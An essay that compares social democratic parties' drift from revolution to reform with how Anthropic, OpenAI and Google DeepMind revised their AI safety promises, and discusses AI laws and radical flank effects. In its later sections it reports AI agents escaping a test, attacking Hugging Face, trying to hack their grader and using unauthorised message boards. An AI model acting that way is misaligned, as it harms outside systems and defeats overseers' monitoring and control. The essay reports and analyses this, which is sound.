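Robert Michels, a German sociologist who had belonged to the party, attributed its caution to its paid officials. In *Political Parties* (1911), he argued that hundreds of thousands of members cannot run an organisation together, so they hire officials. The officials learn to negotiate, edit newspapers and keep accounts, and the members come to depend on them. They also control the party press and the agenda of its congresses, which makes them hard to remove. Many were former manual workers who now earned their living as editors, insurance managers or keepers of party taverns, and they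 would lose that living if the government banned the party again. Michels concluded that such people protect the organisation even when this undermines its purpose, which later sociologists called goal displacement.

Michels argued that leaders escape their members' control and become more moderate, but they can do the first without the second, as Lenin did. Officials may also be cautious because their members are, and there is little sign that most German workers wanted an uprising before 1914. Michels called rule by a few an "iron law", which was too strong. In the 1950s Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues studied an American printers' union in which two organised parties competed for office and leaders regularly lost office.

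### From nationalisation to Godesberg

German Social Democrats nationalised very little even after a revolution put them in power. In November 1918 the new government appointed a commission on socialisation, chaired by Kautsky. Most of its members recommended public ownership of the coal mines, but in March 1919 the government settled for a law that regulated the coal industry and left the owners in place. Few socialists had worked out how to run a public industry, and ministers feared that experiments would cut output while people were cold and hungry.

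The party had no policy for the depression when it came. Hermann Müller, its chancellor, lost his coalition in March 1930 in a dispute over unemployment insurance. At the party congress the next year, the trade unionist Fritz Tarnow said socialists had to be both doctors at capitalism's sickbed and heirs who could hardly wait for the end. When he and two colleagues proposed a large programme of public works, the party's leaders turned it down. Some feared inflation, and some believed that a slump had to run its course.

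The Swedish Social Democrats tried public works from 1933, and in 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes supplied a general theory for such policies. A government could keep employment high by spending more when private demand fell, without owning any factories. In a talk published by ZNetwork (2005), the economist Robin Hahnel quotes the American socialist Michael Harrington, who thought that social democrats had never found out how to socialise an economy and that Keynes had solved a different problem for them. Socialisation came to mean managing a growing capitalist economy and directing part of its surplus.

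In West Germany the SPD kept demanding public ownership of heavy industry and lost three elections in a row. It won 29 per cent of the vote in 1949 and 32 per cent in 1957, when the Christian Democrats won an outright majority. Two years later the delegates at Godesberg adopted the new programme by 324 votes to 16. The party's share then rose at each of the next four elections, reaching 46 per cent in 1972. Willy Brandt became its first post-war chancellor in 1969. Przeworski's arithmetic would predict this rise, though Brandt's popularity also helped.

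### What the reforms delivered

The gains were large. German public social spending rose from about 5 per cent of national income in 1930 to more than 20 per cent by 1980. German workers averaged about 3,000 hours a year around 1870 and average fewer than 1,400 today, although part-time work accounts for some of the fall. In Sweden, the richest 1 per cent's share of all income fell from about 20 per cent just before the First World War to 4 or 5 per cent around 1980.

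Social democrats were only partly responsible for this. Bismarck introduced health insurance in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889, partly to draw workers away from the socialists, and a Christian Democratic government greatly raised West German pensions in 1957. The two world wars destroyed fortunes and led to higher taxes. Inequality also fell in the United States, which never had a large socialist party. But strong labour movements seem to have taken the changes further. Around 1980, Sweden spent roughly twice as large a share of its national income on social programmes as the United States.

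Ownership changed much less. In the 1970s, after four decades of mostly Social Democratic government, companies in the Wallenberg family's sphere made up about 40 per cent of the Stockholm stock market's value. West German workers gained seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, but outside coal and steel the shareholders kept the deciding vote.

Some gains did not last. The German government decreed an eight-hour day in November 1918, and five years later another decree let employers go back to ten hours in many cases. The top 1 per cent's share of Swedish income has at least doubled since 1980, counting capital gains. Social democrats carried out some of the reversals themselves. In Sweden they abolished the inheritance tax in 2004. In Germany an SPD government replaced the earnings-related benefit for the long-term unemployed with a lower flat rate in 2005.

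The reformers gave up the goal of changing who owned industry, but their reforms worked in the sense that they improved people's lives. A pensioner in 1975 was far better off than her grandmother had been, regardless of who owned industry. Luxemburg would have replied that owners who keep their power can take the gains back. They took back some, but most of the welfare state has lasted for more than half a century.

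Dropping an aim is not always a failure. By 1959 Germans could see what state ownership had produced in East Germany, and a party that ignored this would have been foolish. Organisations that learn and organisations that drift both revise their promises, but the timing should differ. A learning organisation revises its promises after new evidence appears, tightening some and loosening others, while a drifting one mostly loosens promises that are about to become hard to keep.

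### Three predictions for AI companies

A company that hopes to make AI safer by building it goes through a sequence rather like the one Przeworski describes. Building frontier models takes billions of dollars, so the company needs investors and customers, who expect a steady supply of better models. Each step makes it harder to stop. The electoral arithmetic does not apply, since a company can survive without half the market, but Michels's account of paid staff applies fairly directly to researchers who own shares in their employer.

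If the comparison holds, we should expect companies to loosen their safety promises around the time keeping them starts to require sacrifices. We should also expect safety staff to come to describe the danger in terms acceptable to the company, and "do not build it unless it is safe" to gradually become "build it with safeguards".

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks within those limits. Outsiders can use these promises as a clear starting point for judging what the companies have done since.

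### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has the longest and best-documented record. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to meet the safeguards. A footnote added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's interest in such policies, described the pause as perhaps the most notable part.

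Anthropic kept the promise in the first major revision, in October 2024, but changed the rules around it. It extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Early signs of a model copying itself without help would lead to more testing and no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically. Anthropic also made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. A new footnote extended the exception for rogue states to ordinary rivals, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without comparable ones.

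Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for the third level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that outsiders were more likely to misuse a model by tricking it. That may be right, but Anthropic still narrowed the standard shortly before first applying it, as the comparison predicts.

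Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This main promise stood until February 2026, when version 3.0 ended it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call that version the most significant update yet. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

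Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safety is at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival, the case that worries people most.

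Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they persuaded few people outside the company. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, and it deserves some credit for rejecting this option.

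Anthropic learned about the uncertainty of tests from experience, but it had foreseen the problem of rivals in 2023 and ruled it out as an excuse. By its own account, no developer had yet paused while careless competitors overtook it. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before keeping it had become much of a burden, because it expected that it would. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so "broke" is arguable, but many people had understood the promise as unconditional.

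Version 3.0 also added requirements for Anthropic. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, though it describes these as public targets rather than "hard commitments". Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks other developers create, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its mission, must approve.

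Later changes mostly went in the same direction. In April, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, according to the web page that records the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). Another change that month clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit, as any company can. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal nearly three months early, with an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

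### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's promises were closer to "build it with safeguards" from the start. Under its first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, it would release a model only if the model's risk with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements in response to careless rivals. Before using the clause, it must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

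The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to stop developing a model with "critical" abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. This rule was first seriously tested in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra because the model might have reached the critical level for hacking. It also paused other training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. A new monitoring system checks everything the most capable models produce during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, and is meant to raise an alarm within half an hour. It adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. OpenAI had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated that model's abilities.

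On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the critical threshold. The model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger safeguards. The rule had made the company stop and spend money, which supports the gradualists, but the stop lasted only weeks and ended with the release of the kind of system the rule covered. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, saying that most of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited its models.

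Google DeepMind moved towards conditional promises earlier than Anthropic. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, it wrote that it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model neared a dangerous level before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The same revision included recommended security levels and a first approach to models that deceive their developers. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for models that manipulate people and extended its safety reviews to some models it used only internally.

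| Date | Company | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Longer gaps between tests, exception for careless rivals | Threshold for speeding up AI research |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Measures may depend on what rivals adopt | Recommended security levels, work on deceptive models |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion no longer a tracked risk, clause on rivals | Reports on safeguards as well as abilities |
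| May 2025 | Anthropic | No protection required against sophisticated insiders | First use of third-level safeguards |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | None found | Threshold for manipulation, more internal reviews |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | End of the unconditional promise to pause | Regular risk reports, some outside review |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Start of a rewrite, outcome unknown | Compulsory monitoring, pauses in training |
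| November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | None found | Outside evaluators at work in both companies, six-week delay at Anthropic |

By a simple count, the companies tightened their rules at least as often as they loosened them. But the rules they loosened were mostly those on when they would have to stop, while the ones they tightened were mostly about what they test, monitor and publish. All three companies' rules now take into account what rivals do. This pattern resembles the German and Swedish record, in which conditions improved a great deal but ownership hardly changed.

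The second half of 2026 fits the prediction about cost less well. OpenAI accepted a large computing bill, and Anthropic delayed its next model when it was no longer generally obliged to. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company. The announcement included rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which bear on Karpf's worry that evaluators will want jobs there. Much of the tightening followed the attack on Hugging Face, so an alarming incident can reverse the drift for a while, though nobody can tell yet for how long.

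OpenAI has moved furthest in its public statements. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared safety standards and argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit comes close to "do not build it", and if OpenAI adopted a binding one, that would count heavily against the comparison.

### Whether safety staff changed their minds

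The evidence about staff is harder to interpret. The employee who led Anthropic's rewrite came from the AI safety movement and had pushed for the change for about a year. The new policy considers "marginal" risk, the danger one company adds to what others already create, while the old one focused on the total danger from the company's own models. Someone who sincerely wants safety can accept that reasoning, but it also suits any company in a race.

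Other employees left rather than accept the company's terms. Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's long-term safety team in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products. Nolan writes that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in recent months, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. These departures show that staff do not simply absorb their employer's view. But the staff who remain agree with the company more on average, so its outlook can shift even if no individual changes their mind.

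Organisation matters here too, as Michels would have expected. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says that its research leaders for each type of risk report to a head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in several areas now share the work. That may bring expertise closer to the models, but a group that sees all the risks together is better placed to tell executives to stop.

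### What happened to the laws

Legislators faced a version of Przeworski's choice between a pure programme and a winning one. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, required them to be able to shut their models down, and let the state's attorney general sue. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

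Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and he left the strongest parts of SB 1047 out of the one that became law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for these companies. California can penalise a developer for ignoring its own framework but cannot block a model.

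New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the law close to California's. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, still requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee them.

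Gradualists see these laws as a first step. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported both of them, and a similar one in Illinois, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough to write good binding rules. Disclosure would supply the evidence for stricter laws later. He thinks this evidence now exists and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. Whether reforms add up depends largely on whether a law granting that power passes. So far, American states have copied the disclosure rules without going beyond them.

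The European Union went further with its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Since August 2025 the Act has required companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable general-purpose models. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and, in serious cases, to have a model withdrawn from the market. Delays to the Act mainly affect other rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and in spring 2026 both the Parliament and the national governments backed a postponement. The rules for frontier models are the best legal evidence that reforms can add up, provided the Commission is willing to use its powers against American companies.

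Much of the effort in Washington has gone into stopping states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1 that July. Supporters then failed to attach a ban to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Mowshowitz calls it absurd to override the states without passing a federal law, and would accept an override only for the specific matters such a law covers. The state laws have survived, which few people would have predicted in May 2025, but their defenders have had to protect modest rules when they could have been strengthening them.

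### What would count against each side

Gradualists can explain away any loosened promise as a lesson learned, and sceptics can dismiss any new safeguard as public relations. To avoid this, both sides have to state in advance what evidence would change their minds.

The strongest evidence for gradual reform would be a company that stops for months under a rule it wrote beforehand, while a rival gains on it. A regulator that blocks a frontier model and survives the lawsuit would be nearly as strong. Either would contradict the prediction that companies abandon their promises when keeping them becomes expensive. Anthropic's present delay doesn't meet this standard because the company chose its length and can end it, although a long extension in January would be stronger evidence.

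Gradualists should lose confidence if the companies keep publishing more while weakening their binding commitments. An early test is whether OpenAI's rewritten framework keeps the duty to stop at the critical level. Another is how Anthropic follows through on a planned proposal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to propose policies on the speed of AI research, in addition to its existing ideas for stopping the release of dangerous models. The comparison with the SPD will look much weaker if Anthropic asks governments for limits that would also bind it, and lobbies for them when they threaten its next model. The comparison will look stronger if Anthropic publishes the proposal and then supports a law that only requires disclosure.

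## Whether outside radicals help or hinder reformers

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened some of their rules in the second half of 2026. The changes came soon after an alarming incident, but campaigners and a senator were also demanding a ban. If those demands contributed to the changes, gradual reformers have reason to welcome the radicals even when they disagree with them. Sociologists call a radical group's influence on support for its moderate allies the radical flank effect. Radicals may frighten the powerful into making concessions to moderates, or they may discredit the moderates and give a government an excuse to suppress everyone.

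Outside radicals both hindered and helped reformers in Bismarck's Germany. In the spring of 1878 two men, neither acting for the socialist party, shot at the emperor within a month of each other. The Reichstag rejected a law against the socialists after the first attempt, but passed one by 221 votes to 149 after the second attempt and a new election. For twelve years the law banned the party's organisations, meetings and newspapers, though its candidates could still stand for election. Bismarck also introduced social insurance during those years, and in November 1884 he told the Reichstag that even the modest progress made so far in social reform would not exist without the Social Democrats and many people's fear of them. The repression also failed to reduce support for the party, whose vote rose from about 440,000 in 1878 to 1.4 million in 1890.

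### Fear of revolution after 1917

The best evidence that fear produces reform comes from the years after the Bolsheviks took power. *Reforming to Survive*, by Magnus Rasmussen and Carl Henrik Knutsen (2022), compares how far different countries expanded social policy. It uses representation at the founding meeting of the Communist International in Moscow in March 1919 to measure how seriously each country's rulers had to take the threat of revolution. Countries with a greater threat cut working hours and extended social benefits more than others did, and some of the differences lasted for decades. The study also uses Norwegian archives to trace how Norway's elites came to fear revolution and made concessions in response.

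Comparing countries cannot fully separate the effect of fear of revolution from the effects of other changes at the time. Governments had asked workers to fight or go hungry in the war and owed them something afterwards. Many countries also gave the vote to more men, and often to women, between 1917 and 1920, and new voters wanted social insurance whether or not anyone feared a revolution. A strong labour movement could both send delegates to Moscow and win shorter hours by ordinary bargaining. The measure is also rough because most of the delegates at the meeting already lived in Russia. The Norwegian archives are therefore important because they offer evidence of what the people making the concessions were thinking.

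The timing in Germany also suggests that employers made concessions because they feared revolution. Large employers had refused for decades to recognise trade unions. On 15 November 1918, six days after the monarchy fell, they signed an agreement that recognised the unions and accepted an eight-hour day. They began to press for longer hours once the danger had receded, and won them with the decree of 1923. Reformers who win concessions from frightened opponents should probably write them into law quickly, although even a law may not last.

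### Experiments on radical flanks

Experiments can isolate a radical group's effect by showing the group to some people and not others, which is impossible with historical cases such as the Bolsheviks in 1918. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) did this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, with two online experiments on 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group and also read about another group in the same movement, which was radical for only some of them. The moderate group won more support when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but radical demands alone did not have this effect. The contrast in tactics made the moderate group seem less radical, so participants identified with it more.

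If this carries over to AI, a campaigner's demand for a permanent ban does little for Anthropic's reputation. Tactics that most campaigners reject would help it more. Even then, the benefit goes to the moderate group, and the cause as a whole may lose support. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) that more extreme protests reduced support for the movement in all six of their experiments, and support for its central cause in five.

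Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposes new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days. The researchers surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

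The gain was 2.6 percentage points, and some of it may have come from other climate news that month, because the survey had no comparison group that was unexposed to the protests. Liking a charity slightly more also doesn't mean someone will vote for the policy it wants. The survey is better evidence against a serious backlash than for a large benefit.

Studies of votes are less encouraging when protests turn violent. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s. The Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in counties near nonviolent protests. To isolate the effect of the April 1968 riots, he used rainfall, which keeps people indoors but has no other obvious connection with how they vote in November. He estimated that the violence moved 1.5 to 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably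 enough to decide the election.

### Whether small reforms drain support for large ones

Radicals have the opposite worry, that moderates take away the demand for anything bigger. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) tested this in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*. They asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax, and told some that they could also introduce a "nudge", which would enrol households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. These people could choose both policies. Across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, support for the tax fell when the nudge was available, even though the nudge would cut emissions much less.

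The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and played down the cost of the tax, support for the tax no longer fell, and the nudge stayed as popular as before. This matters to gradualists because it suggests that a small reform does most damage when its supporters exaggerate its effects. A politician who presents a disclosure law as the answer to dangerous AI, rather than as a way to gather evidence, may weaken support for licensing. An experiment on AI could use almost the same design, with embedded evaluators in place of the nudge and a halt in place of the tax.

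Small reforms can also create allies for larger ones. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015) that subsidies for wind and solar power created companies with an interest in stricter climate policy, and that most governments with a carbon price had supported renewable energy first. Both this effect and Hagmann's could be real, since Meckling's evidence covers what governments did over many years and Hagmann's covers what people said in a few minutes. Companies paid to test AI models might similarly lobby for compulsory testing, though they would have less reason to lobby for a halt.

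### Using accidents and job losses to win a ban

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply this worry about small reforms to AI safety. They argue that people are unlikely to support a ban on research into more powerful AI until they see AI do harm. Ordinary safety work prevents small accidents, so it may leave the public complacent and make the final catastrophe more likely. The paper suggests it could therefore be better to let accidents happen as warning shots.

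Sterri and Skjelbred object that the strategy deliberately makes serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may be unnecessary. They place it on a spectrum with terrorism committed for a good end. But their own alternative, using mass unemployment, has some of the same faults. They write that "workers need to feel the pain" and argue that job losses have to come quickly, because workers who lose their jobs one at a time blame themselves and governments can placate them with small concessions. In the short run this might mean supporting faster automation and opposing labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income.

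Those who defend speeding up automation in order to have AI frozen concede that the strategy is ethically dubious, but consider it less so than using accidents. They argue that society already lets firms replace workers with machines because nearly everyone gains in the long run. This defence does not quite work, because someone using the strategy intends to stop the later gains that make the losses acceptable.

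The two philosophers raise practical objections to their own plan. Skilled people with no job might misuse AI, an economic shock might bring authoritarians to power or raise the risk of war, and dangerous AI might arrive before the unemployment does. To the last, they reply that investors want to see profitable products before paying for the next model, so they expect automation to come first. They are less confident about credibility, because workers are unlikely to follow people who did nothing to save their jobs. Some activists would therefore have to encourage automation while others organised against it, and the plan would collapse if anyone found out.

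German Communists tried something close to this during the Depression. From 1928 their party called the Social Democrats "social fascists" and treated them as its main enemy, and in 1931 it joined the Nazis in a failed campaign to unseat the Social Democratic government of Prussia. Unemployment rose to about six million. The Communist vote rose from 10.6 per cent in 1928 to 16.9 per cent in November 1932, but the Nazi vote rose from 2.6 to 33.1 per cent. Hitler destroyed the Communist Party within months of taking office. Mass unemployment did radicalise people, as Sterri and Skjelbred expect, but the Nazis gained more from it than the Communists who had waited for it.

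Using an accident that nobody wanted is much easier to defend. Campaigners who have tried to prevent accidents can point to one afterwards without having made it more likely, as Social Democrats did with mine disasters. An accident of this kind happened in the summer of 2026, and supporters of a halt could point to it.

### From the Hugging Face incident to the ban bill

By 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Amodei describes a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI announced about a week apart that their models had got into real computer systems without permission, and that both paused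 some of their testing. The agents in OpenAI's case had used unauthorised message boards, according to Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026), and by late August the company was calling the incident a "warning shot" to the world. OpenAI was franker than Sterri and Skjelbred would have predicted, since they expected companies to dismiss a small accident as a glitch.

The first organised response came from the companies' own staff. According to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. The letter, which 1,171 people eventually signed, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. ABC7's *Employees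 at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the letter to the OpenAI incident, but the letter's stated reason is that AI research done by AI could outrun human control.

Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. The Associated Press reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon thought that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of competition and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call the safety work fake. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, added that the company had no plan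 yet for aligning superintelligence. Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns on 9 September and again promised a pause and a ban.

Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September. Altman, one of the rivals who endorsed it, wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI "in recent weeks" (Wheatley, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Gibson (*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026) reports that Altman also told employees OpenAI was considering slowing its AI development. The full text of the ban followed on 23 September.

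Amodei called for a slowdown nine days after a senator proposed a ban and four days after a former employee accused his company of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to look responsible. This is what we would expect if radicals frighten companies into reform.

The earlier dates count against this explanation. Anthropic said in June that an effective slowdown would probably be good, and Kaplan signed the employees' letter five weeks before Sanders announced his bill. If Altman's account is accurate, OpenAI was discussing the matter before Coxon resigned. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, faster progress and the Hugging Face incident, and neither is political. He also probably had much of the essay ready before 8 September, since four days is very little time to settle a three-step plan and commit a company to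 the first step.

People rarely admit that they have given in to pressure, so his stated reasons cannot settle the question. But his main proposal fits the incident better than it fits the ban. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents were doing. Evaluators inside a company might notice sooner, but they would not satisfy someone who wants the company to stop.

The order of events therefore supports a shared cause. The incident and the speed of AI progress alarmed employees, a senator and the chief executives within a few weeks, and each proposed the remedy that suited them. Pressure may still have affected the timing or tone of the chief executives' proposals. If so, the employees are more likely to have applied it than the campaigners for a ban, because Amodei used the employees' phrase, "pacing the frontier", and linked to their letter. Companies also cannot easily replace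 these employees, and had been ignoring calls for a pause since 2023.

There is also a commercial explanation for Anthropic's position. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. A slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits the leader. This explains Anthropic's position better than it explains Musk's endorsement of the essay, since xAI was behind.

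If outside pressure won any concession that month, the government may have made it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Trump was still resisting calls for more oversight when the bill came out. Six days later he signed the voluntary accord with the companies. An accord without penalties is the kind of small concession a government might make to head off a stronger law, but the companies' leaders were also asking for guardrails, so this case, too, has several possible causes.

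### The dispute over a mass movement

Most of the pressure in September came from employees and politicians. Some campaigners want to add a mass movement, and the sharpest case against one is Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). Leicht argues that a movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, while useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. His example is a limit of 10^25 training operations, which he thought was already unworkable. A year later, Sanders and Casar put that number in their bill. A low limit is only a minor fault in a bill meant to pause the whole frontier, but it will be very hard to defend if ordinary research projects start to exceed it.

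A movement also needs to see whether it is winning. Road safety campaigners could count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits when the count stopped falling. Nobody can count reductions in extinction risk, so Leicht expects an AI movement to drift towards causes with more visible results, such as jobs or dislike of technology companies. This would be another case of the goal displacement Michels described, but caused by members instead of officials.

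Leicht also objects that organised support looks fake. He credits spontaneous public opposition with persuading the Senate to reject the ban on state AI laws, and thinks senators would have discounted it if safety groups had paid to organise it. He accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public sees the two as clearly separate. Campaigners and policy experts in AI safety often share funders, so he expects the experts to get the blame for what the campaigners do. Simpson and his colleagues described two distinct groups to their participants, so their experiments do not rule out this problem. Leicht prefers small organisations with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

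Supporters of a movement reply that the quiet approach has been tried and hasn't worked. Companies fought even SB 1047, which its backers considered moderate, and Trump cancelled the executive order that insiders had won from Biden. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, one of Ostarek's co-authors, told Transformer that some experts underestimate how well the public can understand complex subjects. She thinks a movement can contain very different groups if they agree on an overall goal, as climate campaigners do. Her example of a helpful radical flank is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the protests and the group admitted it had failed, but according to Social Change Lab, moderate groups working on insulation then made progress.

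Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes the British campaign against the slave trade as a model. The campaign combined lobbying in Parliament with mass petitions, and it succeeded against a very profitable business, which is encouraging for people who want to stop another one. But it took twenty years to end the trade and about thirty more to end slavery in most of the empire, and few people who fear superintelligence think they have that long.

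Leicht is more convincing about how a movement might go wrong than about the alternative. Narrow groups can win narrow laws, but it is hard to see how a dozen such laws would add up to licensing or a halt. The public support he wanted to protect has also survived a year of louder campaigning, judging by the November votes on data centres. His call to separate campaigners from experts seems the most useful part of his argument, because the two can keep separate funders and staff even if they disagree about methods.

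Keeping a distance from radicals becomes urgent for reformers if somebody turns to violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by a man said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Transformer reports that Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. In Simpson's experiments violent tactics made moderates look better by comparison, which might imply that an attack on an AI executive would help Anthropic's policy team, but evidence from real politics suggests otherwise. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* They found no overall benefit from having an armed group alongside, and fewer people took part when there was one.

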